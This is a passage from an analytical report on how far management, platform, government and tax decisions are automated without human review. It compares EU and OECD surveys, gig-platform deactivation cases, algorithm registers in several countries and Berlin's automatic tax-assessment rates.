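US managers gave unusually uniform answers. More than three-quarters said their firm had ten or more of the 15 tools, and very few reported fewer than eight, while most European firms had three to five. The difference was greatest for the most intrusive tools. According to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, 55% of US firms monitored workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6% in Europe. American firms may use far more of this software, but the answers would also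 look like this if some managers agreed to every item on the list.

### Why the European surveys disagree

Three other surveys from 2024 cover all 27 EU countries. De Micheli, Dente and colleagues compared them with the OECD's in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, and concluded that they don't support any single benchmark.

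| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey | Workers | A computer program monitors their performance, allocates their tasks or determines when they work | 42.3% of workers |
| Eurobarometer | Workers | Their workplace uses digital tools for any of six functions, including hiring and safety | 51.3% of workers |
| ESENER, a survey on workplace risks | Whoever knew most about health and safety at workplaces with five or more employees | Machines, systems or computers automatically allocate work or monitor performance | 14.5% of companies |
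| OECD, four EU countries | Mid-level managers | Any of the 15 tools | 79% of firms |

Some of the gap could arise because one survey counts companies and the other counts workers. Suppose 86 firms have 10 employees each and 14 have 50. If only the 14 larger firms use algorithmic management, and use it on all their staff, then 14% of firms use it but 45% of workers are subject to it.

Firm size can't explain the whole gap between the two surveys, though. In ESENER, 28% of large companies used algorithmic management, compared with 13% of the smallest. Weighting companies by number of workers would therefore raise the overall figure from 14.5% to about 28% at most, unless the very largest employers use it far more than other large ones. In the Working Conditions Survey, 53% of employees at companies with more than 250 staff reported it, almost double the share of large companies that said they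 used it.

The rest of the difference must come mostly from who was surveyed and how the questions were phrased. A health and safety manager may not know what the scheduling software does. The Eurobarometer question was about the respondent's whole workplace, so an accountant at a warehouse could answer yes because software directs the order pickers. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) also covered more functions than the Working Conditions Survey did. In Germany, 16.5% of companies used algorithmic management according to ESENER and 78% according to the OECD, although both surveys were of employers and took place in the same year.

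The three surveys produce different country rankings for algorithmic management. Denmark has the highest share in the Working Conditions Survey, at 70.1% of workers, but is below the EU average in Eurobarometer, at 47%. Finland has the highest share in both Eurobarometer and ESENER, but is slightly below average in the Working Conditions Survey. If the surveys differed only in how strictly they measured the same thing, the order of the countries should be similar despite different levels. A ranking from any one survey is therefore weak evidence about where managers have handed over the most work to software.

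### Two results from one survey

In October 2026, Eurofound, the EU agency that runs the Working Conditions Survey, published its own analysis, *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*. It reports figures that look much lower than 42.3%: a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees, allocates tasks to 18% and determines the working hours of 10%.

The two results can be compared by asking how many employees have at least one of the three. The answer must be between 19%, if the smaller groups fall entirely within the largest, and 47%, if no employee has more than one. If the three practices were spread independently of each other, it would be

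$$1 - (0.81 \times 0.82 \times 0.90) \approx 40\%$$

Monitoring and automated task allocation probably overlap more than that, because Eurofound found that both are most common in the same sectors, such as finance and transport. The true share by Eurofound's definition is therefore probably below 40%.

The figure is most likely higher because De Micheli and colleagues also counted weaker answers. In Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026), a worker counts only if a program does the task "to either a large extent or some extent". Including people who answered "to a small extent" could easily add several points. Eurofound's analysis also covers only employees, while the survey includes the self-employed.

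Of the three practices, allocating tasks and setting hours are decisions, while monitoring produces information that a manager may act on. Eurofound's figures imply that software allocates tasks, sets hours or does both for between 18% and 28% of employees. Even that range includes cases where a manager approves the schedules before employees see them.

### The Commission's worker survey

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a larger survey, AIM-WORK, in late 2024 and early 2025, interviewing 70,316 people by phone. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias et al., 2025) treats monitoring separately and defines algorithmic management more narrowly, as management tasks that automatic systems perform with little or no human input.

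| Practice | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Software allocates shifts | 24% |
| Software allocates tasks | 21% |
| Automatic points or prizes for performance | 13% |
| Automatic ranking against colleagues | 12% |
| Automated instructions | 10% |
| Shifts could be cancelled automatically after a low rating | 7% |
| Software sets the pace of work | 5% |
| Customer ratings determine who gets work | 4% |

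This definition comes closest to that of a fully automated decision, but the questions were looser. Interviewers asked people whether their shifts were "automatically allocated" through a device such as a computer or phone. The question didn't mention human input, so a nurse whose manager writes the roster by hand and publishes it in an app could reasonably answer yes.

That ambiguity may explain part of the difference from Eurofound's results. The two surveys found similar rates for task allocation (21% and 18%) but not for working hours (24% and 10%). Employers often use an app to send out rosters that a person has written, so the wording would affect answers about working hours most.

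The question on canceled shifts was whether an employer *could* cancel a worker's shifts automatically, so the 7% is the share of people who believe this could happen to them. It doesn't show how many had lost a shift that way.

Workers also can't see most of what happens before they get a decision. *Algorithmic Management* (Holubová, 2022) reports that about a third of 1,395 respondents said their workplace used algorithmic management tools, a third believed it didn't, and the rest didn't know. If everyone who gave a definite answer was right, the true share among these respondents could be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds. Workers who know about the software may still not know whether a supervisor checks its output.

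Even if every respondent answered accurately, the surveys would measure the share of workers affected, not the share of decisions automated. They count an office worker with an automated monthly roster the same as a warehouse worker who gets several hundred automated tasks in one shift.

### What the surveys can show about trends

The best available comparison over time is between AIM-WORK and an earlier, smaller Joint Research Centre survey of Germany and Spain. In 2022, software allocated shifts to just over 10% of German workers and almost 20% of Spanish workers. In AIM-WORK, the figures were 23% and 32%. If the two surveys are comparable, the share roughly doubled in Germany and rose by more than half in Spain in about two years.

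That would be very fast growth, which is a reason to doubt it. The first survey was exploratory, and both countries rose by about the same 12 or 13 points, which could happen if the sample or the wording had changed for both. The comparison is some evidence that automated scheduling is spreading, but not enough to estimate a growth rate.

The other surveys offer less evidence of trends. Eurofound has run the Working Conditions Survey eight times and could eventually produce a long series, but it describes its analysis of algorithmic management as a snapshot. Urzí Brancati and Curtarelli used an earlier wave of ESENER for a study of digital worker management, which the Joint Research Centre published in 2021. ESENER could show a trend only if both waves included the same questions. The OECD and Eurobarometer figures each come from a single wave.

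News reports can obscure how old a figure is. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, October 2025) described the current situation using a study for the European Commission. That study covers the period only up to September 2023, according to the Commission's *Study exploring the context, challenges, opportunities, and trends in algorithmic management* (2025). Comparing its 25% of workplaces with ESENER's 14.5% for 2024 would suggest that algorithmic management had declined by two-fifths, which is very unlikely.

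De Micheli and colleagues also estimate that the share of workers affected could rise from 42.3% to 55.5% "in the medium term". This estimate comes from a model, so it can't serve as a second data point in a time series.

### How gig platforms decide

In AIM-WORK, people whose only digital tool at work was a mobile device experienced 1.6 of the eight practices on average, against 0.9 for people who used only a computer. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues see a resemblance to gig work, in which the phone that delivers the instructions also records the worker's performance. A ride on a typical app goes like this:

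1. A passenger requests a trip, and software calculates the fare.
2. The software chooses a nearby driver and offers the trip at a certain rate of pay.
3. The driver has a few seconds to accept.
4. The app records the route, and the passenger rates the driver.
5. Other software looks for low ratings and signs of fraud. The company may then suspend or close the driver's account, which is known as deactivation.

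No manager could review the first two steps in the time available, so software makes almost all of these decisions alone. On some other platforms, workers pick their own tasks or clients choose a worker from a list, so a person makes the match, although software determines which names they see first.

The automated share of deactivations needs to be calculated separately from that of offers, because offers vastly outnumber deactivations. For a driver who gets 5,000 offers in a year and then loses the account, the automated share of all 5,001 decisions would be 99.98% if a person reviewed only the deactivation and 100% if nobody reviewed any of them.

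Surveys of gig workers have measured surveillance better than the decisions platforms make with the data. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) describes a survey of people who work entirely online, such as programmers and teachers. According to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), three-quarters of them reported constant time tracking, two-thirds reported monitoring of their communications and half reported screen surveillance. These figures don't show how often a platform used the data to cut someone's pay or close an account.

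### Deactivation in court

The best-known legal challenge to automated dismissal took place in Amsterdam, where drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola under the GDPR. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said its staff had investigated first. In March 2021 a district court accepted this and ruled that the decisions therefore fell outside Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions. The Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was more than symbolic.

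Uber replied that it did have meaningful human review and that the ruling concerned only a few drivers, whose accounts it had closed years earlier. So few cases can't show what share of Uber's deactivations had only nominal review. But anyone counting these decisions would have recorded them as human in 2021 and as automated in 2023, although the facts were the same. A platform's own count of "human-reviewed" deactivations would depend just as much on what it accepts as review.

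The Ola case was more about pay. The district court found that Ola's software had deducted money from drivers' earnings with no human involvement, which made the deductions automated decisions under Article 22.

Drivers can also use the GDPR to request their own data. Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2025) combined the records of 258 British Uber drivers, covering 1.5 million trips. They found that Uber's typical share of the fare rose from 25% to 29% after the company introduced a new pricing system. Uber said it didn't recognize the figures. Trip records like these are good evidence of what the software paid, but they can't show whether anyone at Uber reviewed a deactivation.

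Surveys of drivers also can't establish how many decisions were made without human review. In 2023 the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group, and Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' organization, surveyed 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in California. About two-thirds said a company had deactivated them, temporarily or permanently. Drivers who had been deactivated had more reason to respond, so the rate among all drivers is probably lower. Many of those deactivated also said they got no explanation. Without one, a driver has no way to know whether a person made the decision.

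### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024. It applies to platforms that organize people's work, and the amount of human involvement it requires depends on the decision:

- A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm.
- Software may make other decisions, such as refusing a payment. The worker can ask for an explanation and then for a human review, and the platform must answer the request for review within two weeks.
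- At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers. It must also employ enough trained people with the authority to override those decisions.

*A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's plans for the law, summarizes this as a requirement that humans take or review decisions with major consequences. If a person must take the decision to deactivate a driver, the driver keeps working until someone agrees to it, but if a person only reviews the decision on request, the driver may lose two weeks' income before anyone looks.

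EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, and at least one seemed certain to be late. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) reports that progress across the EU had been slow by August and that the Czech government expected the key parts of its law to apply only from January 1, 2027. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reports that in May the German government was still drafting its law and didn't plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including mandatory data sharing requirements* lists the directive as implemented on the deadline, but this doesn't show that every country had passed a law by then.

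Different starting dates would complicate comparisons between countries, but a bigger obstacle is that the directive doesn't require platforms to report the number of deactivations, or how many began with a recommendation from software. Platforms must tell national authorities how many people work through them and on what contractual terms, along with average hours and income. With regular updates, these figures would provide a good count of workers, which could serve as the denominator for a deactivation rate.

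The share of deactivations made without human review would also stop being informative once the law applied, because every platform that complied would report zero, even one whose staff approved each recommendation after a second's glance. The override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the software's recommendation, would be more informative. If software proposed 10,000 deactivations in a year and staff rejected 1,500, the review changed many outcomes. If staff rejected three, either the software was extremely accurate or the review was nominal, and an authority could examine a random sample of the cases to find out which.

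Platforms would need little extra work to produce these numbers, because the directive already requires them to give workers written reasons for each restriction, suspension or closure. But those reasons go only to the worker, while the statements of reasons for removed posts go into a public database.

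## Public registers of government algorithms

Governments disclose more about their software than gig platforms do, mostly through algorithm registers. These public lists briefly describe algorithmic systems that government bodies use. The main registers have thousands of entries between them, but none shows how many decisions officials leave to software. In 2024, the US federal inventory included a question for agencies about whether some of their systems could act without a person, but the question was dropped a year later.

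### One entry, field by field

A register entry is a form that a government body fills in about one system. One example is Hurricane Score, a model that the US Department of Homeland Security used in managing immigration cases. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the department's answers in the 2024 and 2025 editions:

- Purpose: the department wrote that the score "supports more consistent and efficient case reviews".
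- Data: in 2024 the personal characteristics that the model used included country of origin. In 2025 the department no longer listed it.
- Risks: the department named false positives and bias in 2024, but only false positives in 2025. It conceded that a wrong score could lead to requirements that were too strict or too lenient.
- Role of the human: in 2025 the department described the score as "one of many factors" in managing a case. This implies that a person decides, but not how closely they look or how often they depart from the score.
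- Appeals: in 2024 people had an established way to contest the outcome. In 2025 the department answered that the law precluded an appeal.
- Legal basis: the US form has no field for this. The Dutch one does.

The department explained none of these changes, and it retired the model in July 2026.

Some entries give more detail about automation. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, a municipality describes cameras that read number plates at a pedestrian zone. Software checks whether each vehicle may enter and sends an enforcement officer pictures only of suspected violations, so no person reviews the permitted vehicles. Calculating the share of decisions automated would require the number of vehicles in each group. American health insurers describe a similar split between approvals and refusals.

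### The main registers compared

| | Who reports | Entries | How the form covers human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | All government bodies, under cabinet policy | About 160 (August 2023), 1,034 (July 2025), 1,450 (June 2026) | Free text |
| United Kingdom | Central departments and relevant arm's-length bodies | 6 (spring 2024), 59 (May 2025), 136 (August 2026) | Free text |
| United States | Federal agencies, except defense and intelligence | 710 (2023), 2,133 (2024), 3,611 (2025) | A multiple-choice question for some systems in 2024, none in 2025 |
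| Canada, AI register | Compiled centrally from existing records | 409 (November 2025) | No separate field |
| Canada, impact assessments | Federal bodies that automate administrative decisions | Public for about 12 of 303 known tools | A question on full or partial automation |

The Dutch register had about 160 algorithms when Janssen (2023) examined it in *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*. Registration has been cabinet policy since 2022, but Hermiq's *Dutch Algoritmeregister*, a software vendor's guide, describes the legal duty to register as still being developed. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) lists 41 entries as high-risk AI, 653 as impactful algorithms and 757 as other algorithms, so more than half are systems that the government bodies themselves consider less important.

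The UK's register is a collection of forms that follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a minister's answer to Parliament. In the latest count, a private compilation titled *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, Tesseract Academy found records from 73 public bodies.

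The US inventory leaves out much of the software most likely to make decisions without human review. *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", as the survey of US health insurers did. The Dutch register includes such systems, among them a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to examine first. The US total is more than twice the Dutch one, but the two countries count different things.

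Since 2019, a Canadian federal directive has required agencies that automate administrative decisions to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a system's risks, and publish the results. In November 2025, the government added a broader AI register, which it presented partly as a tool to reduce duplication between departments (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzes all 409 entries in the register. About 86% of the systems are for government employees and only 21% use personal information, so most of them probably make no decisions about members of the public.

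The register also leaves the human's role unclear in some serious cases. The border agency uses a tool called Fuzzy Search, which draws on 28 banks of personal data, to flag high-risk travelers and goods. The tool's entry gives almost no information about how officers review the flags, so they might treat a flag as one hint among several or have to search everyone it flags.

### Entries that describe decisions without a person

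No published study seems to have counted these entries across a whole register. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from 17 sources and merged questions such as "human review required" and "human intervention" into one field. It measured whether each register had the field and whether government bodies had filled it in, but not what they answered.

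The 2024 US inventory comes closest to a count. For systems that could affect people's rights or safety, agencies had to say whether the AI could "carry out a decision or action without direct human involvement" when the impact might be significant. Das and colleagues report that more than 60% answered no. Fewer than 40% therefore answered yes, but the exact share is unclear because agencies often left questions blank.

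Even an exact count would need careful interpretation. An agency could truthfully answer no for a system that makes only minor decisions by itself. A yes means that the system can act alone, which it might do once a year or in every case. Anyone can download the 2024 file and count the answers by agency, but OMB removed the question from the 2025 edition, so the answers can't show a trend.

The Dutch cabinet chose to rely on the Algorithm Register rather than create a separate inventory of automated risk selection, in which software picks people for checks. A motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, then called for a list of all algorithms whose selections have consequences for people without meaningful human intervention. Unlike the register's three categories, such a list would separate systems that decide from those that advise.

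Readers can try to classify entries themselves, but the descriptions often don't give enough information to do so. The five examples below are not a random sample. The US and Canadian descriptions come from the two studies led by Das.

| System | What the software does | Does it decide without human review? |
|---|---|---|
| Number-plate cameras, Netherlands | Checks vehicles and sends suspected violations to an officer | Yes for permitted vehicles, apparently not for violations |
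| New care providers, Netherlands | Ranks providers for the health inspectorate by fixed rules | It sets priorities, but the inspectorate follows up |
| Quick Disability Determinations, US | Picks out claims that are very likely to succeed | No, a person makes the final decision |
| Security Screening Automation, Canada | Flags areas of concern for officers | No, officers make the final decision |
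| Electronic Social Insurance Number automation, Canada | Verifies identity documents "when certain criteria are met" | Unclear |

The American disability model selects who gets a quick answer, so it affects applicants before anyone has looked at their claims. A person still decides each claim, so the last column alone doesn't show the model's full effect.

Free-text answers can also change even if the system stays the same. In 2024 the US Department of Veterans Affairs compared Nediser, a medical imaging tool, to a trainee radiologist who drafts reports for a senior doctor to review. In 2025 the department wrote only that the tool "always requires human in the loop". Someone coding the entries might record specialist review for 2024 and unspecified review for 2025, although the department reported no change to the tool.

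### Why growth in entries is not growth in automation

The UK's register grew almost tenfold in a year because of a new reporting requirement, not because departments had bought that many more algorithms. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that the government added 53 records in the 12 months after it made the standard mandatory for central government, bringing the total to 59.

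The next increase came partly from a backlog. The government had promised to publish records of all the relevant tools its departments had identified by March 2025 by the end of that year. It met the target, and the total reached 125, according to the *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an account on the OECD's AI policy site. Records published in late 2025 could therefore describe tools that had been running for years.

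Dutch entries also seem to follow deadlines. A minister told the Tweede Kamer (2023) that the government aimed to have all high-risk AI in the register in 2025. The Ministry of Economic Affairs wanted its organizations to finish their inventories by the end of that year. The register grew by 81 entries in December 2025, its largest monthly rise in the year to June 2026, and by 20 in May 2026. Software is unlikely to have spread four times as fast in December as in May, so the monthly figures probably reflect when officials did the paperwork.

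Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported that AI use cases in the US had more than doubled in a year, from 1,757 to 3,611. But the 2024 file that Das and colleagues used has 2,133 entries, probably because it includes late submissions, and the increase from that figure is 69%.

NASA alone accounts for over a quarter of the 69% increase. It reported 425 use cases, up about 2,260% according to FedScoop, which implies only about 18 the year before. The number of agencies submitting use cases also rose, from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

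Das and colleagues matched 1,332 uses between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Agencies listed 584 of them as deployed in the first year and 579 in the second, so the number in operation hardly changed even though the inventory as a whole grew by two-thirds. The matched group can't show how many new systems agencies introduced.

Many entries also describe systems that nobody uses. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 3,611 US entries, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The 2024 rules required agencies to keep retired systems on the list and mark them as no longer in use. By 2025, 258 of the 1,332 matched uses were retired, and 128 of those had still been in planning or development a year earlier. Canada's register also includes past systems, and 44% of its entries were in development.

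Changes in definition can lower the total as well as raise it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial products in aggregate, on the grounds that listing every instance had become impracticable. An agency can now give thousands of employees an AI assistant without adding an entry to the main list.

OMB also replaced the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" labels with one "high-impact" category. Of 272 matched uses with either old label, 44 fell outside the new category, so agencies didn't have to answer questions about monitoring, training and appeals for those uses. Agencies apply the category inconsistently. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons didn't. A drop in the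 number of high-impact entries would so be poor evidence that the government had become more cautious.

### Systems that are missing

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 20 inventories in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. It recommended that 15 agencies add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance. Some of the inventories' later growth may come from these corrections.

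People outside government had to find some of the systems in the Government of Canada's AI register before it listed them. The register's official description includes access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions among its sources. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organizations appear in the register. Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications, doesn't appear under that name, although lawyers and researchers have criticized it for years.

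The impact assessments are less complete. Das, Tessono and colleagues cite a study of 303 automated government tools in which only 4% had a public assessment. The rest aren't necessarily violations, since some tools may not have needed an assessment. But a count of automated tools in the Canadian government based on published assessments would miss nearly all the tools that researchers already knew about.

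Unusually, the Dutch dashboard identifies the public bodies that have published no entries. In June 2026, roughly 40% of the country's 342 municipalities, including Maastricht and Zwolle, had published none. Only 2 of 25 regional public health services and 6 of 25 safety regions, which coordinate emergency services, had published any. Some of the missing bodies may have no relevant algorithms, but that seems unlikely for most of the cities.

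Comparing two independent lists can give a sense of how much both leave out. Das and Guha checked the UK's 133 records against 135 British entries in Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection, and could match only six. If both lists were random samples of the same set of systems, that set would contain about

$$\frac{133 \times 135}{6} \approx 3{,}000$$

systems. That is very likely too high as an estimate of what is missing from the UK register. The European collection includes many pilots and has its own rules about what to include, and the researchers may have missed matches where names differed. Still, an overlap of six makes it difficult to treat either list as a census.

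### What registers are good for

Despite these gaps, registers are often the easiest way to learn that a decision is automated. Dutch lawyers have long known of some automated decisions. *Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* (2018), an article in a Dutch law journal, lists benefits, tax assessments, student finance and traffic fines from number-plate cameras among the decisions made without direct human intervention. A register can add less familiar systems from hundreds of municipalities to such a list and name the body responsible for each.

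Knowing that a system exists makes other research possible. A journalist who finds the pedestrian-zone cameras can ask the municipality how many pictures its officers rejected last year. A person who gets a fine can find out that software selected the picture. Old editions are useful too. Without the 2024 file, readers of the 2025 entry for Hurricane Score would not know that the department had previously reported a way to appeal.

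Registers are less useful to people who need to judge how well a system works. In *Co-constructing Sociotechnical AI Governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied how Dutch ombudsmen and civil society groups used the register's information on an algorithm called Avola. They found it too abstract to be meaningful to outsiders, and warned that merely declaring a risk assessment could give the public a false sense of security. They favor involving these experts in designing registers, since designers have mostly consulted the general public.

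### Fields that would turn registers into decision statistics

One Dutch system calculates allowances for 5.7 million households a year, according to a Tweede Kamer document, but it would be a single entry in a register.

Three invented entries show what a few more fields would add:

| | Decisions a year | Made without human review | Reviewed cases in which staff overrode the software |
|---|---|---|---|
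| Benefit recalculations | 10,000,000 | 9,900,000 | 20,000 of 100,000 |
| Parking permits | 40,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 of 30,000 |
| Grant rankings | 10 | 0 | 4 of 10 |

From the list alone, a reader could learn at most that two of the three systems make some decisions without a person. With the volumes, the reader can calculate that 98.7% of all decisions are automated, but only 25% of parking permit decisions and no grant decisions. The override rates are 20%, 10% and 40%, so human review is more than a formality in all three offices.

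Agencies could calculate these figures from their own case records if the records show who or what made each decision. The UK form already has a free-text field for the frequency and scale of a tool's use, which could become a required number. Das and colleagues also recommend a permanent identifier for each system, a record of every change to the form, and an explanation of when reviewers see a case and whether they can reject the software's output. If the registers also included annual volumes, researchers could follow a system for years and distinguish a real fall in human review from a change in what agencies report.

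Canada could add fields such as case volumes and override rates to the second version of its register, which is due by the end of 2026. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa suggests downloadable data and a dashboard like the Dutch one that tracks the number of entries over time. The plan in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* lists training data, quality assurance, accountability, success metrics, bias, privacy and security, but not case volumes or override rates.

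## Government case statistics on automated tax, benefit and permit decisions

Some agencies count how many cases they close without an official, which can't be learned from a list of government systems. The most detailed series covers German income tax. In Berlin, software alone made 4% of income tax assessments in 2016 and 25% in 2024. Germans call this percentage the *Autofallquote*, or automatic case rate. It nearly matches this report's definition of an automation share because it divides fully automated cases by all cases, whether the taxpayer gets a refund or owes money.

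### How tax offices assess a return

A German income tax return goes through these steps:

1. The taxpayer files the return, and the tax office's software adds data that employers, pension funds and health insurers have already sent.
2. A risk filter examines the return. According to Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit (2022), a German tax justice group, it considers such things as the amount and variety of income and how much the figures vary between years, and sorts cases into three risk classes.
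3. The software also picks some returns at random for a full check.
4. If the filter finds no risk and the return isn't in the random sample, the software calculates the tax and issues the assessment.
5. Otherwise an official gets the return, along with automatic notes on what to check. The official can accept the figures, ask for receipts or change the result.

Since January 2017, Section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code has let tax offices assess a return entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. An explanation in the return's free-text field counts as such a reason, so taxpayers can get human review by writing one. But they can't refuse automation in advance. The finance ministry of Baden-Württemberg told the state's parliament that the law doesn't provide for consent and that tax offices inform people through a general notice on their websites.

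Lawmakers in Baden-Württemberg had heard that AI was processing 18% of the state's income tax returns. The ministry's reply, in *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026), confirmed the 18% but explained that the risk filter doesn't use AI. A survey that covered only AI would therefore miss the filter, as it would the older claims software of US health insurers.

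### The German series

Germany's 16 states run its tax offices, and figures for individual states are hard to get. In an answer about tax office staffing, the federal government told the Bundestag (2025) that it publishes only national totals and needs the states' consent to release each state's figures. Most of the known automation rates come from answers to questions by members of parliament.

*Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2025) has the best figures so far, with a rate for every tax office in the city and every year since 2016. The national figures in the table come from a federal government answer that Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit cites. The office columns leave out Berlin International, a tax office that appears only in the 2024 data.

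| Year | Berlin | Lowest Berlin office | Highest Berlin office | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.4% | 2.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| 2017 | 7.5% | 4.9% | 12.9% | |
| 2018 | 11.0% | 7.6% | 16.6% | |
| 2019 | 12.4% | 8.5% | 18.1% | 10% |
| 2020 | 14.8% | 10.2% | 21.4% | |
| 2021 | 17.3% | 12.8% | 24.2% | |
| 2022 | 20.2% | 16.0% | 27.0% | |
| 2023 | 21.4% | 16.7% | 28.1% | |
| 2024 | 25.3% | 19.8% | 32.9% | |

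Berlin's automation rate rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points a year, with the largest rise, 4.0 points, in the latest year. The share of tax returns that an official handled fell from 96% to 75%, a relative decline of about 3% a year. This is much slower than the decline in human review of American health insurance claims (about 11% a year) or Upstart's loans (about 27%).

The national rate for 2024 was probably around 20%. In both 2016 and 2019 it was about 0.8 times Berlin's rate, and the same ratio in 2024 would give 20.4%. Figures from two other states provide a rough check. A finance ministry reply in the Landtag Niedersachsen, the parliament of Lower Saxony, put that state's rate at the national average. Baden-Württemberg's 18% is for 2025 and can't cover the whole year, because the finance minister quoted it on November 17. The full-year rate could be a little lower if people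 with simple returns tend to file early.

At least 17 points of Berlin's 21-point rise must have come from increases within tax offices, rather than from a shift of returns toward offices with higher rates. All 17 offices with figures for the whole period increased their rate every year, and each gained at least 17 points overall. The mix of returns within each office could still have shifted toward simpler ones, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

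### Why the rates differ and grow slowly

Berlin introduces new tax software in all its offices at about the same time, so differences in their automation rates probably come mostly from their taxpayers. In 2024 the rate was 33% in Marzahn-Hellersdorf, a district of large housing estates, and 20% in wealthy Zehlendorf, where more people are likely to have rental income or investments. It was 0.3% at the Berlin International office, which, judging by its name, probably handles cross-border cases.

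Differences between states are harder to interpret. The federal and state governments have developed common tax software since 2007 in a project called KONSENS, but by mid-2019 only 189 of its 364 finished products were in use in every state. A Council of the EU document describes Germany's digital progress in tax as slow, partly because of the division of tasks among the states. Baden-Württemberg's rate may be lower than Berlin's because its taxpayers have more complicated finances, because its offices set up the software differently, or both.

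New tax laws also slow automation. Berlin's finance department listed more than 20 laws since 2016 that had created extra manual work, at least for a time. Many affect only a few cases, such as rules on cross-border tax avoidance, but others affect ordinary households, such as a higher limit on childcare costs. Some of the manual work was temporary. Tax offices issued paper certificates to online traders until a change in the law in July 2021 made this unnecessary.

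The department doesn't measure how much any of these laws lowered the automation rate. It argues that their main effect is indirect, because programmers who adapt existing software to a new law can't extend automation at the same time. Maintenance was 26% of the KONSENS budget in 2024, almost as much as the 29% for regular development. The states also added €60 million for modernization that year. Berlin's automation rate had its largest increase in the same year, but new funding usually takes longer than that to produce working software, so the timing is weak evidence that the money caused the increase.

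To explain its figures, Berlin would need, among other tools, a KONSENS module that analyzes the automation rate. The module has been available for some time, but the city hasn't installed it because it is short of staff and has given other tasks priority.

A pilot that five German states began in spring 2026 could raise the rate faster. The tax office prepares the return for the taxpayer. Moschinski (2026), in *Ämter übernehmen die Steuererklärung*, reported that about 45,000 people in Schleswig-Holstein had used the service and that it should eventually benefit about one million people nationwide. Germany had over 20 million income tax cases in 2019, so a million more automated assessments would add at most five percentage points to the national rate. The actual gain would be smaller because the people who can use such a service have simple finances, and software already assesses some of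 their returns without human review. If no official reads the prepared return, only the taxpayer can catch a mistake before the assessment takes effect.

### What German auditors found

The random sample is supposed to show how often the risk filter misses errors, but this only works if officials check the sampled returns thoroughly. Suppose 5% of the returns the filter marks as safe contain an error, and officials notice only 40% of the errors in the sample. The tax office would then estimate an error rate of 2% and might conclude that it could safely automate more.

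Auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate found that officials weren't doing these checks properly. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) reported that tax offices handled the randomly selected returns no more thoroughly than any others, and had no specific instructions on how closely to look. The auditors found faults in 60% of the assessments they examined, which cost €175,000 in lost tax. Because officials had done this work, the faults don't measure the accuracy of automated assessments, but they do show that a return can be taken out of automated processing and still not get a careful review.

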